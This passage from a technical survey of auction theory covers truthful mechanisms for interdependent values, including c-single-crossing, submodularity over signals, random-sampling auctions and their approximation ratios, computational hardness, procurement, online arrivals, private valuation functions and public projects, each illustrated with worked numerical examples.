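Knowing the distribution may not help either. Suppose there are three bidders, and each signal is independently 1 with probability 0.01. The highest value is 1 when at least two signals are 1, which happens with probability 0.000298. The most average welfare a truthful rule can achieve is 0.0001, and picking a bidder at random achieves it. The average highest value is 2.98 times as large, and this ratio approaches 3 as high signals become rarer.

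### Limiting the effect on rivals

In these constructions, a signal matters enormously to rivals and hardly at all to the bidder who holds it. Single-crossing rules this out completely, but Eden and colleagues relax it by degrees. Values are c-single-crossing, for some c ≥ 1, if for all i and j and at every combination of signals

c × ∂v_i/∂s_i ≥ ∂v_j/∂s_i.

A bidder's signal may therefore raise a rival's value by up to c times as much as it raises the bidder's own. When c = 1, this condition is the global form of single-crossing. For the wildcatters, whose values are 2s_1 − 1 and 3s_1 − 2, c = 1.5. For the two retail chains in the earlier example, c = 1.18, and for two collectors with v_i = s_i + 2s_j, c = 2. If Bob values a sound house at 11 and an unsound one at 10, c = 99.

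The condition is useful because if bidder i's value is at least 1/c of the highest, it remains so as i's own signal s_i rises. For each 1 that a higher s_i adds to i's value, it adds at most c to any rival's.

With two bidders, this leads to a simple deterministic rule. The rule starts with both signals at their lowest level and gives the item to the bidder with the higher value there. That bidder also wins at all higher levels of their own signal, as truthfulness requires. The rule then raises the other bidder's signal by one level and repeats. Every winner either has the highest value or had it at some lower level of their own signal, so the ratio is at most c.

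Suppose the wildcatters' reserve is never below 2/3. At 2/3, the tract is worth 1/3 to firm 1 and nothing to firm 2, so firm 1 wins there and at every larger reserve. Firm 2's value is (3s_1 − 2)/(2s_1 − 1) times firm 1's, which is always below 1.5. Always choosing firm 2, the second best for a reserve uniform between 2/3 and 2, guarantees no welfare, because the tract is worth nothing to firm 2 at a reserve of 2/3. But if the reserve is uniform, choosing firm 1 instead lowers average welfare by a sixth.

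No deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below c in general. Suppose the two collectors' signals are 0 or 1. At (0, 1), the values are 2 and 1, so collector 1 must win to keep the ratio below 2. At (1, 0), collector 2 must win for the same reason. Truthfulness then requires each of them to win at (1, 1) as well, which is impossible.

### Many bidders with two signal levels

Eden and colleagues also achieve a ratio of c for any number of bidders if each signal is either low or high. Their rule goes through the combinations of signals, starting with those that have the fewest high signals. If any bidders with high signals have at least 1/c of the highest value, the one among them with the highest value wins. This choice doesn't restrict who can win at other combinations, because a high signal can't rise further. Otherwise, the bidder with the highest value, who must have a low signal, wins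 at this combination and at the one where only their signal changes to high.

These commitments never conflict. Suppose the rule chooses bidder i with a low signal when j's signal is high. It does so because j's value is less than 1/c of i's. If j's signal were low instead, j's value would still be less than 1/c of i's, by the earlier reasoning in reverse. Raising i's signal from there can lift j's value to at most c times i's, so the rule does not choose j when j's signal is low and i's is high.

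With two signal levels, even lotteries can't do much better when there are many bidders. Eden and colleagues let a bidder's value be 1 if all the other signals are high, plus 1/c if the bidder's own signal is high. If exactly one bidder has a low signal, that bidder's value is 1 and everyone else's is 1/c. Averaged over the n possible choices of the low-signal bidder, truthfulness again limits the chance of choosing that bidder to 1/n, so average welfare is at most about 1/n + 1/c. If c = 2 and there are 100 bidders, the ratio of optimal welfare to the lottery's welfare is at least 1.96.

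### Why three bidders are harder

A ratio of c is no longer always possible for a deterministic rule when there are three bidders and one of them has three signal levels. In a counterexample by Eden and colleagues with c = 2, bidder 1's signal is 0, 1 or 2, and the other two bidders' signals are 0 or 1. Three of the twelve combinations are enough to rule out a ratio of 2. Their values, multiplied by 1,000 and rounded, are:

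| Signals (s_1, s_2, s_3) | v_1 | v_2 | v_3 | Who has at least half of the highest value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(2, 0, 0)** | 3.4 | 7.4 | 3.4 | Only bidder 2 |
| **(1, 1, 0)** | 14.5 | 8.1 | 17.8 | Bidders 1 and 3 |
| **(0, 1, 1)** | 9.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 | Only bidder 1 |

Bidder 2 must win at (2, 0, 0), and so also at (2, 1, 0), where only bidder 2's own signal is higher. Likewise, bidder 1 must win at (0, 1, 1), and so also at (1, 1, 1). Bidder 1 cannot win at (1, 1, 0), because it would then also have to win at (2, 1, 0), where bidder 2 wins. Bidder 3 cannot win at (1, 1, 0) either, because it would then also have to win at (1, 1, 1), where bidder 1 wins. The auctioneer therefore has to choose an unsuitable bidder at (2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) or (1, 1, 0), which makes the ratio about 2.2 at best.

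### Adding bidders one at a time

For any number of bidders and signal levels, Eden and colleagues put the bidders in a fixed order and introduce them one at a time:

1. The first bidder is the provisional winner. The auctioneer treats the signals of all later bidders as being at their lowest level.
2. When bidder j arrives, the auctioneer raises j's signal, level by level, to the reported one.
3. At each level, j replaces the provisional winner if that bidder's value is less than 1/c of j's, or less than 1/((j − 1)c) of the highest value among the first j bidders.
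4. The provisional winner after the last bidder's arrival gets the item and pays its value at their critical signal, as in the generalised Vickrey auction.

This rule is deterministic and truthful, and its ratio is at most (n − 1)c. Each new bidder adds at most c to the ratio, rather than multiplying it by c. To see why, suppose i's value is at least 1/α of j's, and then a third bidder's signal rises. The increase in j's value is at most c times the increase in the third bidder's value, and so at most c times that bidder's new value. Whichever of i and the third bidder has the higher value therefore has at least 1/(α + c) of j's value.

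The order in which bidders arrive can matter a lot. Suppose there are five bidders, A to E, and c = 2. A's value is twice the number of other bidders with high signals, and each of the others has a value of 1 if their own signal is high and 0 otherwise. All the signals are high, so A's value is 8. Suppose the bidders arrive in the order B, A, C, D, E. When A arrives, the auctioneer still treats C, D and E as having low signals, so A's computed value is 2. B's value is half of that, so B stays the provisional winner. A's computed value rises with each later arrival, but only a new arrival can replace the provisional winner. B therefore wins, even though A's value is 8 times B's, a ratio of (n − 1)c.

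Eden and colleagues guard against such bad orders by choosing the order at random. In the example, A loses only when second in line, so average welfare is ⅘ × 8 + ⅕ × 1 = 6.6, which gives a ratio of 1.21 at this combination. Every order gives a truthful auction, so the randomized auction is universally truthful, meaning that it stays truthful even if bidders know the order in advance.

The random order guarantees a ratio of 2c if values are concave, which here means that a signal never adds more to any value when the other signals are higher (later work calls this submodularity over signals). To see why, we can pair each order with the one that swaps the bidders who come before the highest-value bidder with those who come after. Whatever share of that bidder's value the first group's signals account for in one order, the second group's signals account for at least the rest in the other. So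 the bidder's computed value on arrival, averaged over the two orders, is at least half of the true value. The provisional winner's value at that point is at least 1/c of this computed value, and the provisional winner's value never falls later.

Without concavity, a bidder's value may become apparent only once the last few signals are known, and the guarantee weakens to 2c^1.5 × √n. With 100 bidders and c = 1.5, the ratio of optimal to achieved welfare is at most 3 for concave values and about 37 otherwise. A fixed order guarantees only a ratio of 148.5, which is worse than the 100 from picking a bidder at random, but it doesn't need a lottery.

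### When everyone's signal counts the same

An auction can also improve on choosing the winner at random without limiting c. In *Prior-Free Clock Auctions for Bidders with Interdependent Values*, Gkatzelis, Patel and colleagues (2021) allow a signal to affect rivals' values far more than its owner's, but limit how many kinds of information there are. For example, suppose each of 100 firms has drilled one test hole and found it either wet or dry. Each firm's value may rise in any way with the number of wet holes, but can't depend on which firms drilled them.

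A ratio of 2 is then possible, however many firms there are. At each combination of signals, the auctioneer gives the firm with the highest value a ½ probability of winning, and lets it keep that probability if its own hole turns from dry to wet. Suppose 40 holes are wet. The firm with the highest value must get ½. Another firm must get ½ only if it would have the highest value were its own wet hole dry, which would leave 39 wet holes. Only one firm has the highest value at 39, provided the auctioneer breaks ties consistently. At most two firms must therefore get ½, and the auctioneer can give it to both.

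With k signal levels and ℓ kinds of expertise, the same argument gives a ratio of ℓk(k − 1)/2 + 1, and Gkatzelis and colleagues prove that no truthful auction can guarantee a better one. For three levels and one kind of expertise, the ratio is 4. If every bidder has a different kind of expertise, the ratio is no better than that from choosing a bidder at random.

They also design auctions in which bidders can more easily see that honesty is in their interest. In the example with wet and dry holes, the auctioneer rejects a random firm and learns its result. This narrows the possible number of wet holes, which may rule some firms out as the best choice. The auctioneer rejects those firms too, learns their results, and continues until one firm is left. The best firm survives if certain other firms, at most four, are rejected before it. This happens with probability at least 1/5, so the ratio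 is at most 5. In a version where each firm answers by staying in or dropping out, the worst outcome of an honest answer is always at least as good as the best outcome of a false one.

### Computing the best rule

These auctions each achieve a ratio that holds for a whole class of valuation functions. Loiseau and colleagues instead ask how hard it is to find the best truthful rule for one particular set of valuation functions, without assuming any form of single-crossing. The input is a table of every bidder's value at every combination of signals, which has n × k^n entries for n bidders and k signal levels.

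If lotteries are allowed, a computer can find the best rule in time polynomial in the size of the table. The unknowns are each bidder's chances of winning at each combination of signals. These chances must sum to 1 at each combination, and truthfulness requires that a bidder's chance not fall as their value rises. The computer maximizes β, subject to expected welfare being at least β times the highest value at every combination. All of these conditions are linear, so this is a linear program, which standard methods solve efficiently.

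For two bidders, the computing time is nearly proportional to the size of the table, even for deterministic rules. If the auctioneer wants a ratio of at most γ, then wherever one bidder's value is less than 1/γ of the highest, the other bidder must win. Truthfulness also means that a win at one combination of signals can force a win at another. For the two collectors with signals of 0 or 1, if collector 1 wins at (0, 1), then collector 1 also wins at (1, 1). Collector 2 therefore loses at (1, 1) and so also at (1, 0), which means collector 1 must win there too. The target is impossible exactly when a chain like this leads from a combination that bidder 1 must win to one that bidder 2 must win. This is a 2-SAT problem, which a computer can solve quickly by following the chains.

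The chains also give a formula for the best ratio. Suppose that if bidder 1 wins at one combination, bidder 1 must also win at another. Let a be bidder 2's share of the highest value at the first combination, and b bidder 1's share at the second. A deterministic rule must choose bidder 2 at the first or bidder 1 at the second, so its ratio is at least the smaller of 1/a and 1/b. A lottery does best by giving bidder 1 the same chance x at both combinations and balancing the two losses:

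x + (1 − x)a = xb + (1 − x).

Solving for x gives a ratio of (2 − a − b)/(1 − ab). Loiseau and colleagues prove that the worst such pair of combinations determines the best possible ratio for the whole table.

| Example | a | b | Best deterministic ratio | Best ratio with a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **House** | 1/10 | 1/10 | 10 | 1.82 |
| **Two collectors** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| **Wildcatters, reserve from 2/3 to 2** | 0 | 3/4 | 1.33 | 1.25 |

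In the wildcatter example, the best lottery chooses firm 1 with probability 4/5. The formula can also give a much better ratio than c. In the earlier example, where v_1 = s_1 + 10, v_2 = 2s_1 and s_1 is between 0 and 5, c is 2. The best ratio is 1, because bidder 1 always has the higher value.

Finding the best deterministic rule is also fast with two signal levels and any number of bidders. A bidder who wins with the lower-value signal must also win with the higher-value one, so the problem reduces to pairing neighbouring combinations of signals, for which efficient methods exist.

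### Where computation becomes hard

For deterministic rules with four bidders, the problem is NP-hard. A method that always solved it in polynomial time would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows such a method. It remains open whether the problem is also hard with three bidders.

Loiseau and colleagues prove hardness by turning a puzzle known to be hard into an auction. Each clause in the puzzle lists three statements, such as "p is true" or "q is false". The aim is to decide whether p, q and the other variables can be set so that exactly one statement in each clause is true.

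Each variable becomes a small group of signal combinations, at each of which only two of the first three bidders are acceptable. When only bidder 1 has a high signal, bidders 2 and 3 tie for the highest value, and the other two bidders value the item at almost nothing. When only bidder 2 has a high signal, bidders 1 and 3 are acceptable, and when only bidder 3 has one, bidders 1 and 2 are acceptable.

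Suppose bidder 1 wins when only bidder 3's signal is high. Bidder 1 must then also win when signals 1 and 3 are both high, so bidder 3 loses there. Bidder 3 must therefore also lose when only bidder 1's signal is high, which leaves bidder 2 as the winner. The same reasoning then makes bidder 3 the winner when only bidder 2's signal is high, and returns to the starting point. The auctioneer has exactly two consistent options:

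| Only high signal | Winner if the variable is true | Winner if the variable is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bidder 1's** | Bidder 2 | Bidder 3 |
| **Bidder 2's** | Bidder 3 | Bidder 1 |
| **Bidder 3's** | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 |

To represent a clause, Loiseau and colleagues join three such groups at one combination where bidders 1, 2 and 3 are all acceptable. The winner there determines which statement is true. Further links keep each variable consistent across clauses. Bidder 4 takes the item at combinations that the puzzle doesn't use.

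If the puzzle has a solution, some truthful deterministic rule is fully efficient. If it has none, every such rule must, for some signals, choose a bidder with almost no value. Even telling whether the best ratio is 1 or exceeds 1,000 is therefore NP-hard. The construction doesn't make lotteries hard to compute, since a lottery can split the probability among the acceptable bidders.

With two bidders or two signal levels, every truthful lottery is a lottery over truthful deterministic rules, so the best lottery can be universally truthful. With at least three of each, Loiseau and colleagues find truthful lotteries that no such mixture can reproduce. In these, a bidder who knew how the lottery would turn out might gain by lying.

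Even a polynomial-time method may be impractical because the table is so large. With ten bidders and ten signal levels, it has 100 billion entries. An auctioneer needs only the winner at the reported signals, but Loiseau and colleagues prove that finding even that one winner under a best rule can require looking up a number of values proportional to k^n.

To see why, suppose two bidders tie for the highest value at every combination of signals except one, where one of them has almost no value. If that is bidder 2, bidder 1 must win there, and a chain of implications may then require bidder 1 to win at the reported signals too. If it is bidder 1, the same may apply to bidder 2. The auctioneer can't tell who should win until they find the exception, which could be almost anywhere in the table.

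The auction that adds bidders one at a time avoids this search. Its running time is proportional to n²k log k, so ten bidders with ten signal levels require a few thousand steps rather than billions. But it relies on c-single-crossing, and its guarantee can be well short of the best possible ratio.

### Procurement

In a procurement auction, a buyer wants to hire the contractor with the lowest cost. The conditions for truthfulness are the same as before, except that a contractor's chance of winning must never decrease when their own cost falls. The ratio now compares the expected cost of the chosen contractor with the lowest cost.

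Loiseau and colleagues adapt the house example. Alice and Bob are now contractors bidding to renovate the house, and again only Bob knows its condition. Alice would repair it, which costs her 1 if it is sound and 100 if it isn't. Bob would rebuild it for 10 either way. If the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid, Bob can report that a sound house is unsound, win the contract and collect 100.

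| Rule | Cost if sound (lowest cost 1) | Cost if unsound (lowest cost 10) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always Alice** | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| **Always Bob** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Coin toss** | 5.5 | 55 | 5.5 |

If Bob's cost is even slightly lower for a sound house, no truthful rule does noticeably better than the coin toss. But the coin toss now has a ratio of 5.5, compared with 1.82 when Alice and Bob were buying the house. If Alice's cost is 1 or 10,000 and Bob's is 100, the ratio rises to 50.5, and more extreme costs can raise it without limit.

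When a seller has two bidders, a rule that picks the best one half the time secures at least half of the highest value on average, even if the other bidder's value is zero. When a buyer is choosing between two contractors, picking the best one half the time gives no such guarantee, because the other's cost has no upper limit. The random-bidder rule therefore fails in procurement, as does any other method that ensures only a fixed chance of picking the best candidate.

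## How much better are the guarantees when signals have diminishing effects?

The examples in which no truthful rule can beat a ratio of n rely on signals that matter only in combination. In *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, Eden, Feldman, Fiat, Goldner and Karlin require that signals don't reinforce one another, whereas c-single-crossing limits how much a signal can affect rivals' values. Their auction has a ratio of 4 for any number of bidders.

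### Submodularity over signals

Submodularity over signals (SOS) is the concavity condition that improved the guarantee for bidders added in random order: one signal's effect on a value never grows as the other signals rise. To state it exactly, let s_-j and t_-j be two combinations of everyone's signals except j's, with no entry of t_-j lower than the same entry of s_-j. Then for every δ ≥ 0,

v_i(s_j + δ, s_-j) − v_i(s_j, s_-j) ≥ v_i(s_j + δ, t_-j) − v_i(s_j, t_-j).

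If v = √(s_1 + s_2), raising s_1 from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the value when s_2 is 0, but only 0.24 when s_2 is 4, so SOS holds. If v = s_1s_2, the same increase adds 0 when s_2 is 0 but 4 when s_2 is 4, so SOS fails.

SOS neither implies single-crossing nor follows from it. If two bidders both have the value s_1s_2, each signal affects them equally, which satisfies the global form of single-crossing, but raising one signal strengthens the effect of the other, which violates SOS. In the house example, only Bob has a signal, so no other signal can strengthen its effect. SOS therefore holds however much a sound house is worth to Alice, even when single-crossing fails.

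| | SOS holds | SOS fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Single-crossing holds** | v_i = s_i + ½s_j | v_1 = v_2 = s_1s_2 |
| **Single-crossing fails** | The house, the wildcatters | A value of 1 only if all the other signals are high |

### Bidders who only supply information

In the random-sampling auction of Eden and his co-authors, no bidder who can win affects the computed value of a rival who can win:

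1. Bidders report their signals.
2. The auctioneer tosses a coin for each bidder. Heads makes the bidder an informant, who cannot win, and tails makes the bidder a contender.
3. The auctioneer computes a provisional value for each contender from the informants' signals and the contender's own, treating all other contenders' signals as being at their lowest level.
4. The contender with the highest provisional value wins, and pays what the item would have been worth to them at the lowest signal that still wins.

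An informant can't win, whatever they report. A contender's report changes only that contender's own provisional value, so a higher signal never lowers their chance of winning. Both arguments hold for every outcome of the coin flips, so the auction is universally truthful.

The auctioneer uses all the signals to set the price in the last step, including those ignored when choosing the winner. Suppose three collectors have signals of 8, 7 and 1, each values the painting at their own signal plus half the sum of the others, and the coins make only the third an informant. Collectors 1 and 2 then have provisional values of 8 + ½ = 8.5 and 7 + ½ = 7.5. Collector 1 would have won with any signal above 7, so the price is 7 + ½(7 + 1) = 11, and the painting is worth 12 to them. If the auctioneer charged only 7.5, collector 1 would exaggerate a signal of 6 to win, because the painting would still be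 worth 10 to them.

The ratio of 4 comes from two losses of at most one half each. First, the bidder with the highest value is a contender half the time. Second, when that bidder is a contender, their provisional value averages at least half of their true value. This follows from pairing each possible group of informants with the remaining rivals, as with random orders. Under SOS, the provisional values based on the two groups sum to at least the full value, and the coins are equally likely to make either group the informants. The winner's provisional value is at least as high as this bidder's, and the winner's true value is at least their provisional value, so average welfare is at least a quarter of the highest value.

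In the house example, Alice values the house at 1 if it is unsound and 100 if it is sound, and Bob values it at about 10 either way. If both are informants, nobody gets the house. If only Bob is an informant, Alice wins. If Bob is a contender, he wins whether or not Alice is one too, because the auctioneer ignores his report when computing her provisional value, which is then only 1. Alice therefore wins a quarter of the time and Bob half the time. Average welfare is 5.25 for an unsound house and 30 for a sound one. Giving a sound house to Alice would yield 100, so the ratio in that case is 3.33. The ratio approaches 4 as Alice's value for a sound house grows, so no analysis could prove a guarantee better than 4 for this auction.

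An auctioneer who knows how signals are distributed doesn't need to choose informants at random. Some fixed choice must do at least as well on average as a random one, so it achieves at least a quarter of the average highest value.

The guarantee also weakens gradually when SOS narrowly fails. If the inequality holds after its left side is multiplied by some d ≥ 1, the same auction has a ratio of 2(d + 1). No truthful auction's ratio can grow more slowly than √d.

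### Why lotteries are necessary, and why 2 is the limit

The house example satisfies SOS, so its limits apply here too. Without a lottery, no truthful auction can guarantee a fixed share of the highest value under SOS. With a lottery, the best ratio for the house rises from 1.82 towards 2 as the gaps between Alice's and Bob's values grow, so no truthful auction can guarantee a ratio better than 2 under SOS.

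With two bidders, a coin toss already achieves 2. The task is to get close to 2 with many bidders.

### Reaching 2 with two signal levels

Amer and Talgam-Cohen (2021), in *Auctions with Interdependence and SOS*, achieve a ratio of 2 for any number of bidders when each signal is either low or high. Their rule gives each bidder either a ½ chance of winning or none. It goes through the combinations of signals in order, starting with those that have the fewest high ones. If two bidders with high signals have values that sum to at least the highest value, each gets a ½ chance. Otherwise the bidder with the highest value gets a ½ chance, and the auctioneer may keep the item the rest of the time. A bidder who gets a ½ chance with a low signal must also get one when that signal turns high and the others stay the same.

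Two bidders, i and j, may both have such commitments at the same combination of signals, where a third bidder k has a higher value than either. Bidder i had the highest value when i's signal was low, so k's value was no higher than i's in that case, and the same holds for j. Under SOS, k's value when both signals are high is at most the sum of k's values in those two cases, and so at most the sum of i's and j's current values. Giving i and j ½ each therefore yields at least half of k's value.

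Most of the proof shows that the rule never runs out of acceptable choices. The auctioneer may have to work through all 2^n combinations of signals to apply the rule, so Amer and Talgam-Cohen present it mainly as proof that a ratio of 2 is possible.

### From 4 to 3.315

For signals with any number of levels, *Better Approximation for Interdependent SOS Valuations* (Lu, Sun and Zhou, 2022) combines two auctions that do badly in different situations. Random sampling does worst when one bidder's value is far above the rest, because the item goes to someone with a much lower value whenever that bidder is an informant. If each bidder is an informant with probability p, and r is the second-highest value divided by the highest, random sampling secures at least p(1 − p)(1 + pr) of the highest value.

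Their other auction does best when one value stands out. It rewards each bidder's contribution, which is the share of the highest value that would disappear if that bidder left and took their signal with them:

x_i = ½ × [1 − (highest value among the others with s_i at its lowest) / (highest value of all)].

A higher s_i can only raise the denominator, so i's chance of winning never falls. The bidder with the highest value wins with probability at most ½. The others' probabilities also sum to at most ½, because under SOS, the drops in the highest value from separately lowering each signal to its minimum sum to no more than that value. The bidder with the highest value wins with probability at least ½(1 − r).

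Lu and colleagues use the contribution rule with probability 0.21, and otherwise use random sampling with p = 0.54. With these numbers, the terms in r cancel out, and the combined auction always secures 0.3016 of the highest value, a ratio of 3.315. For the house, the auctions compare as follows:

| Auction | Welfare if unsound (highest value 10) | Welfare if sound (highest value 100) | Ratio for the house | Guarantee under SOS |
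|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coin toss** | 5.5 | 55 | 1.82 | n |
| **Random sampling** | 5.25 | 30 | 3.33 | 4 |
| **Contributions** | 4.5 | 50 | 2.22 | None |
| **Combination** | 4.8 | 33.8 | 2.96 | 3.315 |
| **Amer and Talgam-Cohen** | 5 | 55 | 2 | 2, for two signal levels |

The coin toss is best here because there are only two bidders. With four or more bidders, the 3.315 guarantee is better than that of a random choice. In March 2026, Loiseau and colleagues still gave 3.315 as the best known ratio for SOS in general and 2 as the best known lower bound.

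### Several items

Single-crossing makes full efficiency possible for one item, but it is much less useful when there are several. Suppose two bidders each want one of two paintings, A and B, and only bidder 1 has a signal:

| Bidder 1's signal | Bidder 1's values for A and B | Bidder 2's values for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| **High** | 102 and 100 | 100 and 1 |

The signal raises bidder 1's value for each painting by more than it raises bidder 2's. Efficiency requires bidder 1 to get A when the signal is low and B when it is high. But to bidder 1, A is worth 1 more than B when the signal is low and 2 more when it is high. Bidder 1 will therefore choose A when the signal is low only if A costs at most 1 more than B, and B when the signal is high only if A costs at least 2 more. No price difference meets both conditions. In a similar example, Eden and his co-authors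 show that even a lottery can't guarantee more than 85% of the highest total value.

Random sampling still achieves a ratio of 4 for any number of items if values are separable. Separable means that a bidder's value for each bundle is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on the bidder's own signal and another that depends only on the others' signals and satisfies SOS. The guarantee holds even if each bidder has a different signal for every bundle, which generically makes full efficiency impossible.

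The auctioneer again divides the bidders into informants and contenders and chooses the allocation with the highest total provisional value. Each winner pays the provisional value that the other contenders lose because of the winner's presence, plus the part of the winner's own value that the auctioneer ignored. In the example with three collectors, collector 2 loses a provisional value of 7.5 because of collector 1's presence. The auctioneer ignored collector 2's signal, which adds ½ × 7 = 3.5 to collector 1's value, so collector 1 pays 7.5 + 3.5 = 11, as before. Separability ensures that the ignored part doesn't depend on the winner's own report.

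Without separability, Eden and his co-authors achieved a ratio of k + 3 when each bidder has a single signal with k levels. They left open whether a ratio that doesn't grow with k is possible.

### Bidders who arrive one at a time

A seller can't always gather all the bidders before choosing one. In the secretary problem, n candidates arrive in random order, and an employer must accept or reject each of them on the spot. With ordinary values, the best possible ratio is e, or about 2.72. The employer achieves it by rejecting roughly the first n/e candidates, then accepting the next one who is better than all of them.

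Mauras, Mohan and Reiffenhäuser (2024), in *Optimal Stopping with Interdependent Values*, combine this rule with random sampling. With 100 bidders, the first 50 supply their signals but can't win. The next 18 can't win either, but the auctioneer computes a provisional value for each from the first 50 signals and the bidder's own. From the 69th arrival on, the item goes to the first bidder whose provisional value, computed the same way, exceeds those of all earlier bidders since the 51st. The winner pays at the end, when the auctioneer knows all the signals and can compute what the item would have been worth to the winner at the lowest signal that would still have won. The ratio is 4e, or about 10.9, for large numbers of bidders.

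In *Online Combinatorial Allocation with Interdependent Values*, Feldman, Mauras and colleagues (2025) achieve the same ratio with a truthful auction for several different items when each bidder wants only one. Values must be separable and subadditive over signals, meaning that if we split the signals into two groups, the value given all of them is at most the sum of the values given each group alone. If bidders were certain to be honest, the ratio would be 2e, or about 5.4. Nobody has found a truthful rule with a constant ratio for bidders who want larger bundles, and Feldman and colleagues note that this problem is open even with private values.

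### When the valuation functions are private

All of these auctions require the auctioneer to know the valuation functions. Eden, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *Constant Approximation for Private Interdependent Valuations*, question this requirement using the example of oil firms. A firm's signal is its estimate of the reserve, and its valuation function reflects its production cost. They see no reason why the cost should be less private than the estimate.

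If the functions are private, bidders can misreport them too. A bidder who understates their signal lowers rivals' computed values but also their own, and when functions are private, they can offset their own loss by reporting a function that gives them a higher value. *Private Interdependent Valuations* gives an example in which Alice and Bob both value an item at s_A × s_B and both signals are 1. A deterministic auction must choose one of them, say Alice. Suppose instead that Bob's function were ½ + s_B and his signal were 0. The item would be worth nothing to Alice and ½ to Bob, so an auction with any guarantee would have to sell it to Bob for at most ½. The real Bob can therefore report this function and signal, and buy an item worth 1 to him for at most ½.

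To prevent this, the auctioneer must let a bidder's report affect that bidder's own chance of winning essentially only through the computed value v_i(s), and the chance must never fall as this value rises. Single-crossing then doesn't help, because even a lottery can't guarantee a ratio better than n.

The auctioneer can still obtain a guarantee by comparing each bidder's value with what the rivals' values would be if that bidder's signal were at its lowest. A bidder whose value is higher than all of these is a candidate. The bidder with the highest value is always a candidate, and any other bidder can be one only if their signal raises the highest value. If at most d signals can affect a value at any combination of signals, there are at most d + 1 candidates, apart from ties. The auctioneer can give each candidate a 1/(d + 1) chance of winning, which gives a ratio of d + 1.

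Under SOS, every signal may raise the highest value slightly, so everyone could be a candidate. The ratio for the 2021 auction in *Private Interdependent Valuations* grew in proportion to log² n. Eden and colleagues made it constant by using the fact that, under SOS, at most one signal can account for more than half of a value. They round all values down to a scale on which each step is twice the last, with a random starting point, and break ties at random. Small effects then seldom change who is a candidate, and there are at most four candidates on average. Each bidder wins with a quarter of their probability of being a candidate. Rounding worsens the ratio by a further factor of 1.39, to 5.55.

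*Private Interdependent Valuations: New Bounds for Single-Item Auctions and Matroids*, a 2024 paper, lowers the ratio to 5. For each bidder i, the auctioneer imagines all bidders consuming one unit of probability at the same speed. Bidders with lower values start later, and the delay between two bidders is the logarithm of the ratio of their values. As before, the auctioneer computes the rivals' values with i's signal at its lowest. When the unit is gone, i's chance of winning is a quarter of what i consumed.

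The three collectors have signals of 8, 7 and 1. The painting is worth 12 to collector 1, and if collector 1's signal were 0, it would be worth 7.5 to collector 2 and 4.5 to collector 3. Collector 2 starts ln(12/7.5) = 0.47 after collector 1, and collector 3 would start after 0.98. The unit runs out at 0.735, before collector 3 starts, so collector 1 wins with probability 0.735/4 = 0.18. Collectors 2 and 3 win with probabilities 0.16 and 0.04, so the auctioneer keeps the painting 62% of the time. Average welfare is 4.4, and the optimal welfare of 12 is 2.7 times as high. Choosing a collector at random would give average welfare of 10.7. The guarantee of 5 is better than the guarantee from a random choice only if there are at least six bidders.

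These auctions partly answer Maskin's objection that sellers don't know the valuation functions. In the 2021 auction, each bidder reports only their signal and what the item would be worth to them at 2n − 1 combinations of signals. Bidders don't need to know anything about one another's functions, as they do with contingent bids. The auction also applies when each firm privately knows both an estimate of the oil and its own drilling cost, since the cost is part of the function. No truthful auction is efficient in that case if signals are independent.

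However, bidders still need a shared way to describe signals. A wine buyer, for example, must be able to say what a case would be worth if a rival's tasting had gone as badly as possible. The auctioneer also has to trust that the bidders' valuation functions satisfy SOS, because otherwise the probabilities of winning could add up to more than 1.

### How plausible is SOS?

SOS holds in most of the standard models, including the painting formula, any other weighted sum of signals, an average of several estimates of the same mineral reserve, and a value equal to the highest signal. It fits cases where bidders have looked into much the same question, since another survey matters less when earlier ones were already favourable.

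SOS can fail when bidders know about different things that are all necessary for the item to be valuable. If one firm knows whether a tract contains oil and another knows whether the government will permit drilling, good news about one adds little value without good news about the other.

Fixed costs can have the same effect. Suppose each of two firms has tested half of a tract, and each half holds either nothing or half a unit of oil. As in the wildcatter example, firm 2 pays 2 to set up and earns 3 a unit, but it can now choose not to drill. Half a unit would earn only 1½, less than the setup cost, so the tract is worth 1 to firm 2 if both halves have oil and nothing otherwise. Oil in one half then adds 1 if the other half also has oil and nothing if it doesn't, so the relaxed condition fails for every d. SOS held automatically when only one firm had tested the tract.

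The luxury chain in the earlier example violates the diminishing-effects condition only slightly. It values a location at m^1.1, where m is the average of two income surveys, so each survey matters a little more when the other is higher. If survey results lie between 1 and 2, d is about 1.04, and the guarantee of the random-sampling auction rises from 4 to 4.08.

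## Does the conflict persist in public projects, bilateral trade and allocation without payments?

In a single-item auction, the losers get nothing, the seller accepts whatever total the bidders pay, and the rules allow any price. Other settings lack one of these features. Everyone in a town can use a bridge it builds, two people trading a used car have nobody to subsidize the deal, and a university assigning rooms to students may not be able to charge more for the better ones.

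### Public projects

Cohen, Feldman and colleagues (2022), in *Interdependent Public Projects*, study a community that chooses one of m projects. Each resident has one signal, and their value for each project can depend on everyone's signals. Welfare is the sum of the residents' values for the chosen project. A single-item auction is a special case in which project i gives the item to bidder i, and only bidder i values that project.

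In their main example, two residents have these values:

| Project | Resident 1 | Resident 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bridge** | 3s_2 | s_2 | 4s_2 |
| **Library** | ½s_1 + s_2 | s_1 + ½s_2 | 1½s_1 + 1½s_2 |
| **Station** | 2s_1 | 0 | 2s_1 |

Suppose s_2 is 1. The bridge is best if s_1 is below 5/3, the library if it is between 5/3 and 3, and the station if it is above 3. As s_1 rises, the efficient choice moves to projects whose total value rises faster with s_1. Resident 1's own values for the three projects rise at rates of 0, ½ and 2, which puts them in the same order. Charges can therefore make resident 1 want the efficient project, which would be impossible if the two orders disagreed. For example, the town can charge this resident 7/6 for the bridge, nothing for the library and 3½ for the station. Resident 1 is then indifferent between the bridge and the library at 5/3, and between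 the library and the station at 3.

This comparison of rates gives an exact test of truthfulness for what Cohen and colleagues call decomposable valuations. In these, a resident's signal affects that resident's values for all projects through the same function, although its weight can differ between projects. Payments can make a rule truthful if and only if a rise in a resident's signal never switches the choice to a project whose value to that resident rises more slowly. All values that are linear in the resident's own signal are decomposable. If a resident values one project at s and another at s³, the values are not decomposable, because the first rises faster when the signal is below about 0.58 and the second rises faster above it. There is also a necessary and sufficient condition for such values, but it requires adding up changes over whole ranges of signals and is much harder to use.

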